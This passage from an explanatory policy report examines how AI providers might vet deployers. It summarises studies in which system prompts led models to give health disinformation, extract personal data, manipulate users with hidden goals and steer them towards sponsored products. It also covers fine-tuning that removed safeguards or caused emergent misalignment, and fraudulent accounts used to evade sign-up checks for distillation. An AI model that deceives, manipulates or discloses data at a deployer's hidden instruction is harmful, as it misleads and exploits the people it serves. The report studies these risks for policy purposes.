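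Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for lawsuits over frontier models, but expects the threat of being sued to deter developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. The article concludes that liability after the event is not enough on its own and calls for regulation beforehand. It focuses on the companies that train models, but a tutor firm has a similar problem. A spreadsheet of two hundred alarming test conversations would help the firm fix its product, but the next family to sue could use it as evidence.

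### Compulsory insurance

The most serious objection to acting on conduct is that action comes only after somebody has been harmed, and the firm may have no money to compensate them. That risk extends beyond tiny start-ups. A mother sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, in 2024 over her son's suicide, and the state of Kentucky later sued it too. Kahn reported that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. An American bankruptcy usually pauses lawsuits against the company and makes claimants wait alongside its other creditors.

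The usual reply is to require insurance. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and CSIS notes that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. An insurer can then pay if a driver hits a pedestrian, and drivers do not have to prove their good character. Under a similar rule, the tutor firm could launch once it had bought cover for, say, £2 million. Britain's motor insurers also fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured drivers, and AI deployers could pay into an equivalent.

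Insurance may prevent some harm as well as pay for it. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents can charge less to a firm that tests its tutor carefully and logs prompt changes. But this works only if the firm faces a real risk of being sued. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that companies that don't expect to be liable have no reason to buy insurance against harming others. The law could require them to buy it, but if families could never win a lawsuit, the insurer would have little reason to care how the tutor behaved.

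It would also turn insurers into gatekeepers. According to CSIS, underwriters at the insurer Beazley already ask structured questions about how a business governs its AI before agreeing to cover it. An insurer might ask the tutor firm who approves its system prompts, whether anyone has trained in child protection and whether another insurer has refused the founders before. A fitness assessor would ask much the same. The advantage over a single regulator is that a firm that disliked one insurer's decision could try another, but only if several were willing to sell.

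CSIS reports that American state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, and that more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Insurers struggle to price the risk because they often cannot see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether it has safeguards. A few specialists offer cover with limits of $25 million to $50 million, which would be enough for most claims against the maker of an AI homework tutor. If a state made insurance compulsory before more specialists entered the market, many small firms might be unable to launch.

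## How much harm customisation can do

All three positions on vetting depend on how far a deployer can change a model. If a page of instructions can turn a helpful chatbot into a harmful one, it matters a great deal who writes them. Otherwise, providers can let almost anyone customise their models.

The cause of the harm matters too, because different checks address different causes. An identity check may deter a malicious deployer, which intends the harm, by making the firm easier to find. A competence test might catch a careless deployer, which skips a precaution that a competent firm would take. Neither check helps much with unforeseeable harm, where an honest and competent firm has no reason to expect what happens.

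Researchers usually study the harm customisation can do by customising a model themselves and counting its harmful answers. These experiments show what a deployer could do, but they don't measure how many deployers do it.

### Chatbots instructed to lie about health

*Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that a business could reach through an API: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok Beta, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The study used system prompts to instruct each model to answer health questions falsely and to sound authoritative. It then put ten questions to each model twice, which gave 100 answers.

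Eighty-eight of the answers were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama and Grok gave false answers all 20 times, while Claude did so 8 times. One false claim was that HIV spreads through the air, and another was that garlic can replace antibiotics. Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) reported that the answers came with fake citations to real medical journals. The team got similar results in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people can build and share their own chatbots. A patient using one of these chatbots would not see its instructions and would have little reason to doubt it.

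The study used only ten questions and no patients read the answers, so it does not show that anybody would have stopped taking their medicine. But more questions would probably not have much improved the results of the four models that failed every time. In a University of South Australia (2025) statement, Modi called the current protections "inconsistent and insufficient". All five models got their instructions from the same people, so checks on the customer cannot explain why Claude gave fewer false answers. The difference must come from how the providers trained their models or from the filters around them.

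Newer models have since replaced all five, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on the current ones. The closest study is by the same group. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues tested six consumer chatbots in late November 2025, using 90 prompts on six health topics. ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation. Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini produced a good deal of it when the researchers disguised their requests.

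That is encouraging for two of the companies, but the researchers tested the companies' own chatbots as ordinary users. A deployer has more control, because it writes the system prompt. Anthropic does test its models against harmful system prompts. Its 2026 results showed that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to them than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, although it resisted misuse better overall.

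### Chatbots instructed to collect personal information

A chatbot can also do harm by asking questions. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025), a study led from King's College London, reports a randomised trial with 502 adults. Each person talked to one of twelve chatbots, which the researchers built by combining three open-weight models with four system prompts. One prompt was ordinary, and the other three told the model to collect personal details by asking openly, by helping first and then asking, or by adding sympathy and emotional support.

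The ordinary chatbots collected almost nothing. The two blunter approaches collected the most, but people saw more risk to their privacy and more often reported giving false or incomplete details. The sympathetic chatbots collected less than the blunt ones but far more than the ordinary ones. People trusted them about as much as the ordinary ones and were no more likely to report giving them false details.

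The team compared the chatbots with a plain form that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal data. Only 24 per cent of the people who saw the form disclosed anything, against more than 90 per cent of those who talked to a chatbot built to extract personal data.

Most of the details were fairly mild, such as age, hobbies and country. The participants were 19 or older, so the trial provides no direct evidence about a nine-year-old using a homework tutor, although the tutor would have a whole school year to ask for details. The three models were modest ones from Meta and Mistral, and the largest collected the most. In a preliminary comparison, they responded much as GPT-4o did to the same prompts. The method would therefore probably have worked on a frontier model of the time, but this is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

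No provider could have vetted this team, because it ran downloaded models on its university's own computers. A sympathetic prompt may also look much the same whether it comes from a data thief or from a counselling app, which has to ask people about their lives and respond kindly. The difference is what the firm does with the information afterwards, which is a reason to examine the firm and not just the prompt.

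### Chatbots instructed to persuade

The largest study of customised models concerns politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 models tried to change participants' minds on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

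The study measured the effects of prompting and further training separately. A basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinions by 8.3 points. A prompt that told it to use plenty of facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27 per cent more. Some prompts based on psychological techniques did worse than the basic one. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average.

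Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, but the gain depended heavily on the method and the model. Fine-tuning two of Meta's Llama models on about 9,000 successful conversations made no measurable difference. A second method worked better:

1. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a person's mind.
2. At each turn of the conversation, the chatbot's model produced at least twelve possible replies.
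3. The separate model picked the most promising one, and the participant saw only that.

This added 2.3 points for the Llama models, and raised the smaller one from about 6 points to about 9. On commercial models from OpenAI and xAI, it added only about 0.6 points. At the time, the deployer of a frontier model could therefore have gained more from one well-chosen prompt than from this fairly laborious training.

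Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. An honest charity could easily write such a prompt, believing it would make its chatbot more truthful. Before the study appeared, even a competent firm might not have known to check whether the prompt made its chatbot less accurate.

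The provider's changes could matter more than the deployer's. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. A deployer that had passed a fitness test could have ended up with a more persuasive and less accurate product by moving to the newer version, without changing its prompt.

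A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's influence remained. But the participants were paid volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would choose to have long political conversations with a chatbot outside a survey.

Google DeepMind has since run similar experiments on a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, involving 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers gave the model hidden goals through system prompts. One prompt told it to use manipulative techniques. Another gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A control group instead read information cards, which were also slanted towards one side.

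The model produced manipulative replies when the prompt asked for them, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour in tasks that included committing money. The results varied between countries and subjects, so a test on British investors may not show how the same chatbot would affect Indian patients. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict whether it succeeded. A provider that searched its API traffic for manipulative language might therefore miss a deployer whose chatbot manipulates people effectively, even if it stopped less effective ones.

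Many deployers have an ordinary commercial reason to steer users. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which most of 23 frontier models, after a gentle nudge, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. A short request from the user largely undid this, but the user has to suspect the steering before making one. Across ten open models, the most effective wording of the request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average, and on two OpenAI models it cut them to zero.

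These cases show the limits of an identity check. It may well deter somebody who wants to run a fake clinic's chatbot and has reason to fear the police. It would not stop a registered travel agency that gives its real name and sees no harm in earning a commission. Requiring the agency to disclose the commission would be more useful. A political campaign may also be happy to identify itself, and proud of how persuasive its chatbot is.

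### Safeguards lost by accident

A deployer can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Llama 2 on harmless collections of everyday questions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 requests that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade how harmful the replies were.

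After training on one of these collections, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. After training on another, it rose from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent. Llama 2's share started below 1 per cent and rose to 16.1 and 12.1 per cent respectively. The researchers warned that an education company fine-tuning a model for schoolchildren, for example, should not simply rely on the original model's safety.

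The study also showed that a customer could deliberately remove the safeguards at very little cost, and that OpenAI's screening at the time did not prevent this.

A competent firm would have had a good chance of noticing the accidental damage, since it only had to send the tuned model some prohibited requests before launch. An assessor could reasonably ask whether the firm had done so. Repairing the damage was harder. When the researchers mixed 500 examples of safe behaviour into the training data, the rate fell from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, still more than three times the original.

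The models in that study are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI tests fine-tuned models before customers can use them and is closing its fine-tuning service.

A more current risk is that a firm carelessly leaves safety instructions out of its system prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the company's own system prompt includes such instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. It reported a similar benefit from those instructions when it tested Mythos 5.1. A tutoring firm whose system prompt covered hints and fractions but not self-harm might lack this extra protection without knowing it existed.

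Kumma, the talking bear, probably belongs here as well, since nothing suggests that FoloToy wanted its toy to discuss sex with children.

An assessor could ask to see a firm's safety instructions and refuse any firm that had none. A provider could also put a tested set of instructions into every new account and let deployers adapt them. That would cost far less than a fitness test and would reach firms that an assessor had wrongly passed. It would not help if a firm deleted the instructions because they made its AI tutor sound stiff.

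### Harm that a competent firm would not expect

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code as the answers, it began to give malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Few people would have predicted this effect, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance could also cause it. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misbehaviour than absurd advice, and a firm is more likely to overlook subtle mistakes in its training data.

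Two studies from 2026 have repeated the experiment on more models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained two OpenAI models and two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on insecure code, and separately on secure code for comparison. GPT-4o then scored the replies to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-behaved answers:

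| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

GPT-4.1, the newer of the two OpenAI models, had the largest fall in score. None of the four models became detectably less accurate on a standard test of knowledge in 57 subjects, so a firm that tested only its model's factual knowledge would not have noticed a problem.

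Training on the secure code did no harm to the two OpenAI models, which is mildly reassuring after Qi and colleagues' 2023 results on harmless data. But this was not a direct retest, because Qi and colleagues measured whether a model would comply with harmful requests, while Costa and Vicente measured how it behaved when nobody had asked for anything harmful.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found less cause for alarm. They point out that the original experiment's best-known figure, a misbehaviour rate of about 20 per cent, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open-weight models showed it consistently, and both were very large.

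They also found a way to avoid much of the misbehaviour, which appeared late in training, after a model had learned most of its task. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early would have avoided it and still kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. But even a skilled deployer can use only the controls that the provider offers. OpenAI did not give the researchers access to GPT-4o's intermediate versions, so they made each training step much smaller instead, which removed about three-quarters of the misbehaviour.

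A typical company's training data may also be less dangerous than these experiments suggest. Most of the bad advice that Wang and colleagues used was synthetic. When they trained models on text written by people, they saw broad misbehaviour only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Before 2025, no assessor would have asked the tutor firm about emergent misalignment. By late 2026, assessors could expect a competent firm that fine-tunes models to know about it, test for it and stop training early. A competence test can therefore cover this kind of harm only after somebody has discovered it and assessors have learned to ask about it, so the first firms to encounter the next such effect will already have passed the test.

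The provider can often act sooner, because it can examine the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified a pattern in this activity, which they linked to malicious characters in the model's original training text. They could use it to tell misbehaving models from normal ones, sometimes before ordinary tests detected a problem. A business that fine-tunes a closed model through an API cannot run this check. Wang and colleagues also found that further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code.

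*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested another defence, changing the text that a model first learns from, and found that it did not protect models from the effects of later fine-tuning. All four models in the study misbehaved broadly after narrow fine-tuning, including those that had behaved much better beforehand.

Outside researchers cannot easily repeat this work on OpenAI's newest models. GPT-4.1 is the largest model that the company's public service can fine-tune, according to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Deployers face the same restriction, so they can't cause emergent misalignment in the newest models this way either. For now the problem mostly concerns older models and open-weight ones.

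### A model that refuses whoever asks

A provider could put less effort into judging deployers and more into limits that no deployer can remove, like those Anthropic trains into Claude. Such limits also cover customers behind a reseller, whose names the provider may not know. The health experiment suggests that this approach can work to some extent, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave far fewer false answers than the other models under the same instructions. But the protection was incomplete, as Claude still gave dangerous advice 8 times in 20.

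*The Pushback Paradox* (2026) tested twelve models for two desirable qualities that are difficult to combine: accepting correction when told to stop, and resisting exploitation by people who simply give orders. More than half of the models accepted correction but were exploitable. About a sixth neither accepted correction nor were exploitable. Only two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, accepted correction without being exploitable. Models of similar size and ability ended up in different groups, so providers seem to have some choice over how their models behave. However, the test used instructions from users, and a model may give more weight to a deployer's system prompt.

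Refusal works best when an instruction is obviously harmful. A model can learn, for example, to reject an order to tell patients that garlic replaces antibiotics. A system prompt that tells it to be warm and ask children about their day gives it much less evidence of harm, because a good tutor and a data thief might both write that. A model that refused would be useless to the tutor. The prompt that asked for facts and produced more false claims would be even harder to refuse, since it reads like good advice.

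Fine-tuning can also change the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A provider that relied on these refusals would have to retest every fine-tuned model or stop offering fine-tuning on its most capable models.

Some honest customers also need instructions that look harmful. A medical school might want a chatbot to play a patient who believes that vaccines cause autism, so that students can practise talking to one. A model that refused such instructions from everyone would refuse the medical school too. The provider could make an exception after checking who was asking and why, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do for security testers. It would then need to vet only the customers who wanted an exception, and the tutor firm could start work without being vetted.

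## Whether screening keeps harmful deployers out

Vetting does little good if dangerous applicants get in anyway or find what they want elsewhere. Banks and other financial businesses have had to check their customers for about thirty years, and researchers have tested how well some of them do it. The evidence on AI is newer and comes mostly from AI companies.

### An experiment with untraceable companies

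A shell company has no real business, but it can open a bank account or own a house. Most are legal and harmless, but criminals want the ones that nobody can trace to a person. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose standards against money laundering more than 180 countries have committed to, therefore tells countries to make sure the authorities can find the real owner. In practice, this rule depends on whether the businesses that sell shell companies ask customers for proof of identity.

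Around 2010, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether sellers of shell companies ask customers for identification. As they describe in *Global Shell Games*, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 sellers in 182 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs private. In nearly all the emails, they asked which identity documents the seller would need.

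The researchers chose at random which customer emailed each seller. The ordinary customer lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. A riskier one came from a country known for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. Another worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia and was a citizen of a country such as Yemen, a profile meant to suggest terrorist financing. In other emails, an ordinary customer quoted the identity rule, mentioned penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

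Among all the sellers who replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for none at all. The results outside the separate American sample were as follows, as a share of all emails sent:

| Customer | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified ID | Refused | Never replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Quoted the rule | 9.0% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
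| Mentioned penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Offered to pay extra | 6.0% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

The remaining sellers asked for weaker proof, such as an uncertified copy of a passport.

The customer who looked corrupt was as likely as the ordinary one to be offered a company without any identity check, and less likely to be asked for certified documents. Sellers were warier of the possible terrorist, but about one in eighteen still offered him an untraceable company. Quoting the rule to sellers made little difference, so ignorance of it was probably not the main problem. Mentioning the tax authorities cut American sellers' offers without ID from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent.

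Some of the sellers who did not reply might have been turning away a suspicious customer. To find out, the researchers wrote to them again under another name and asked only whether they were still in business. More than 90 per cent ignored that message too, so suspicion does not explain most of the silence.

The experiment measured only offers. The researchers never went as far as paying, so a seller who promised by email not to ask for ID might still have wanted a passport before taking the money. But a criminal can keep asking other sellers. Findley and colleagues calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 8 sellers in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens to get one offer without ID. No seller they approached in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer.

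That last result is the most encouraging one for supporters of vetting. Several of the places that regulate company sellers had near-perfect records of checking identities, while the United States, which did not license them, had one of the worst. Sellers can evidently do these checks when a regulator supervises them. An AI provider that vets its customers under its own policy is closer to the American case, because no regulator tests whether it follows that policy. Frontier providers would be easier to supervise than company sellers because there are far fewer of them, though their resellers would be harder to supervise.

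The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more than 5,400 new approaches, after many governments had tightened their rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers that required no ID rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of approaches, while demands for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. Refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent. The two groups of sellers were different, so the apparent decline may not be real, but there was no sign of improvement.

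Public registers of company owners were a popular reform of that decade. They record what owners declare without requiring proof, and Britain's included an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

OpenAI's business verification compares an applicant's details with official records. A shell company's name and registration number can match those records without showing who controls the company.

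### How much criminal money the rules stop

The experiment tested one rule. It is much harder to say whether anti-laundering controls as a whole reduce crime, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder.

The usual estimates suggest that anti-money-laundering controls stop little criminal money. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze less than 1 per cent of laundered criminal money, and probably around 0.2 per cent. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that European authorities finally confiscated about 1.1 per cent of criminal profits. Ronald Pol, a researcher and longtime critic of the system, argued in 2020 that the controls affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances, and that businesses spend over a hundred times more on compliance than governments recover.

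Defenders of the controls can fairly reply that a low seizure rate does not prove that the controls fail. Each estimate divides the money that authorities seized, which is fairly well recorded, by a guess about total criminal income, so the percentages are much less precise than they look. They also leave out deterrence. If a fraudster gives up because no bank will open an account, the authorities have nothing to seize. Bank records help the police to solve other crimes too, though none of this proves that the controls work well.

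The people who run the system have criticised it. In 2019 David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, said of the measures expected of banks that "there's a 100% failure rate". In 2021 Marcus Pleyer, then its president, complained that most supervisors and compliance officers made sure people filled in forms correctly but didn't focus on the real risks. Findley and colleagues quote both men and point out that every member of the Wolfsberg Group, an association of major international banks, had at some point been caught up in a laundering or related scandal.

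An AI provider could make the same mistake with a fitness test. If a regulator inspected only the provider's paperwork, the provider would have a strong incentive to collect child-protection certificates from the homework-tutor firm but little incentive to read the tutor's conversations.

### Banks that drop honest customers

Strict rules can also make a bank too cautious. A small money-transfer business might earn a bank a few thousand pounds a year, while one laundering case could cost it millions in fines. Examining the business properly also costs money, so the cheapest response is often to close the accounts of every customer of that type, which bankers call "de-risking".

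Barclays announced in 2013 that it would stop serving most of its money-transfer customers in Britain. One of them was Dahabshiil, which carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent to their families in Somalia, which had hardly any banks. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order to keep its account. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated that about 80 per cent limited or did not offer accounts to types of customer they considered a high money-laundering risk. Many such customers were ordinary businesses that handled a lot of cash.

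These cases don't show how many of the rejected customers were honest, and a bank may drop a customer because the account loses money. (Complaints that banks close accounts for political reasons belong to the dispute about free expression.) But banks have a clear incentive to turn away too many customers, because a regulator may punish them for serving a criminal and nobody punishes them for refusing a good customer.

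If AI providers were liable for what their deployers did, they would have an incentive to refuse risky customers rather than vet them. A tutor for nine-year-olds brings in little revenue and could cause terrible publicity. A provider might spend two days examining the firm, or it might refuse all products for children, as Google's rules already do. The provider's record would then look excellent, even though careful firms had also lost access.

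De-risking also pushes customers towards businesses that check less. A family that can't use a regulated money-transfer company may instead send cash with a traveller, and no bank or police force can trace it.

### Fraudulent accounts at AI companies

The best-documented evasion of an AI company's customer checks involves distillation by rival AI developers. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from distilling the companies' models to build competitors.

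Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek.

Anthropic's ownership rule should have kept all three companies out. According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from commercial resellers, which ran networks of fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's service and on cloud platforms. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

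The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy honest customer could exceed in a day. A reviewer who looked at one account, or at its application form, might well have found nothing wrong. Anthropic noticed the campaigns by comparing accounts. Very similar requests arrived tens of thousands of times and focused on a few valuable skills. In DeepSeek's case, supposedly separate customers shared payment methods and synchronised their requests. Other companies that had seen the same activity helped confirm some of the findings.

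Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But by the time Anthropic published its account, MiniMax had already carried out its 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic launched a Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day.

This account comes from Anthropic alone. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly when it published its article. Anthropic competes with them, and it used the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. It also counted only the accounts it caught, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar applications its checks had turned away. The 24,000 accounts are evidence that determined customers can get past the checks, but they are not enough to calculate how often the checks fail.

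Anthropic itself kept its checks at sign-up and afterwards tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said fraudsters used most. It also built more tools to spot coordinated accounts.

OpenAI has had similar trouble with a distillation campaign. Its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, dates the earliest activity it observed to the first week of July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

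*大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI bans coordinated accounts by the thousand, and in some weeks by the tens of thousands. The article draws on OpenAI's description of its wider defences in November. These numbers suggest active enforcement, but also that banned accounts are fairly cheap to replace.

Mass bans can also hit innocent people. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), published on 8 November by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, collected complaints from users who had suddenly lost their OpenAI accounts. Many had shared an account or resold access. Others said they had done neither, and one said they had only used the free version to read academic papers. OpenAI had not confirmed or explained the bans, so some of this may be rumour. The article also mentioned a security researcher whom OpenAI had banned for "Cyber Abuse" and reinstated eleven days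 later with an apology.

The same article reported that OpenAI's new usage policy, due on 20 November, would require companies to get approval before acting as intermediaries for its models. Vetting these resellers may be more useful than vetting every deployer, because there are far fewer of them and one dishonest reseller can let in thousands of customers.

Detecting misuse after granting access also worked in Anthropic's 2025 hacking case. But copying and hacking leave unusual traces. A toymaker whose bear has upsetting conversations needs only one account, paid for with its own card, so a search for coordinated accounts would not find it.

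These campaigns are an extreme test of screening because a large AI developer has money, skilled staff and a strong reason to keep trying. A small-time fraudster might give up when first asked for a passport, and a careless start-up has no reason to hide. But even an ordinary company may be hard to exclude. The toymaker FoloToy was still advertising an OpenAI model months after its suspension.

### The October 2026 bill on copying

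In response, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act in the US House in October, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). The bill would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by organisations from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

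The bill covers organisations headquartered in those countries and any acting under the direction of companies based there. NIST's director could also name others. The agency would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of models and data that has helped the field advance.

Because the standards would be voluntary, the bill would not force a provider to check anyone. It also would not help with a British firm that builds a bad homework tutor. Its sponsors want to protect America's lead. Harrigan told CyberScoop that rivals could stay six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10 per cent of the spending. Whitesides argued that every month without copying is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". On that view, screening can be worthwhile even if it only slows people down.

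### How many refusals would be right

Screening also turns away some honest firms, and the share of refusals that are mistaken depends heavily on how many applicants are malicious. The figures below are invented, because providers don't publish the real ones. They assume that a check catches 80 per cent of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of everyone else, which would be good for a test of character.

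| | Every deployer applies | Only applicants for a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Malicious applicants | 1,000 (0.1%) | 100 (2%) |
| Malicious applicants stopped | 800 | 80 |
| Malicious applicants missed | 200 | 20 |
| Honest firms refused | 19,980 | 98 |
| Refusals that are right | About 4% | About 45% |

The check is equally accurate in both columns, but for each malicious applicant it stops, it wrongly refuses 25 honest firms in the large group and little more than one in the small group. The difference arises because malicious applicants are rarer in the large group, which is also why the classifier flags mostly harmless deployers. This is the best argument for limiting checks to something like the trusted access schemes.

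Whether 25 wrongful refusals are too many depends on what they cost and how much harm the screening prevents. If each refusal costs an honest firm £5,000 in delay and lost work, universal screening would cost honest firms about £125,000 for every malicious applicant it stopped, compared with about £6,100 in the smaller group. That £125,000 might be worth it if a typical malicious deployer would run a fake clinic that harmed hundreds of patients, but it would be too much if the typical one would send some spam.

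Having a person review each refusal could reduce the damage considerably. If a reviewer spent two hours on each of the 20,780 refusals in the large group, the work would take about 24 full-time staff a year, which a company the size of OpenAI could easily afford. Suppose the reviewers cleared nine in ten honest firms and mistakenly cleared one in ten malicious ones. About 2,000 honest firms and 720 malicious ones would still be refused, so roughly a quarter of the remaining refusals would be right. That is still not very good, but the improvement is a strong reason to require human review of appeals.

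The table leaves out careless firms, which are probably much more common than malicious ones. If 5 per cent of a million applicants were careless and the same check identified them as reliably as it does malicious firms, it would stop 40,000 of them and wrongly refuse 19,000 others, so two-thirds of its refusals would be right. Supporters of a competence test could fairly say that the usual arithmetic understates its value. But the check would probably be less accurate for careless firms, because carelessness doesn't show up in a criminal record. An assessor who tried to detect it from a form would probably miss far more than one careless firm in five and refuse many more good ones.

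Screening is less effective when rejected applicants can try other providers. Someone with an 80 per cent chance of failing each check has about an even chance of passing at least once in three tries, and a two-in-three chance in five. This assumes that each provider judges the applicant independently. If providers shared a record of refusals, a malicious applicant would find it harder to get accepted elsewhere, but so would an honest firm that one provider had wrongly refused. Sharing only confirmed violations would be fairer, but the record would then omit applicants who failed a check before doing anything wrong.

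### Where refused deployers go

A firm that every provider refuses can download an open-weight model instead. Whether refusing it still prevents harm depends partly on how capable open-weight models are.

On one broad measure, open-weight models are now about three months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, to find when a publicly available closed model first matched each open one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

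Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is one of the companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude. If Anthropic is right, its failure to keep Moonshot out helped produce the alternative that customers who are refused access can now use. How much of Kimi's progress came from copying is unknown.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by more in hacking than in general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the best open-weight model on its index of hacking skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI, the research group Lee and Barry work with, had estimated that the gap in general ability had averaged four months since January.

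Estimates of the gap also depend on whether the test questions are public. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Open models may have been trained more on the public questions, so the longer estimate is perhaps the better guide for someone choosing a model for real work. All these figures compare open models only with models that companies have released.

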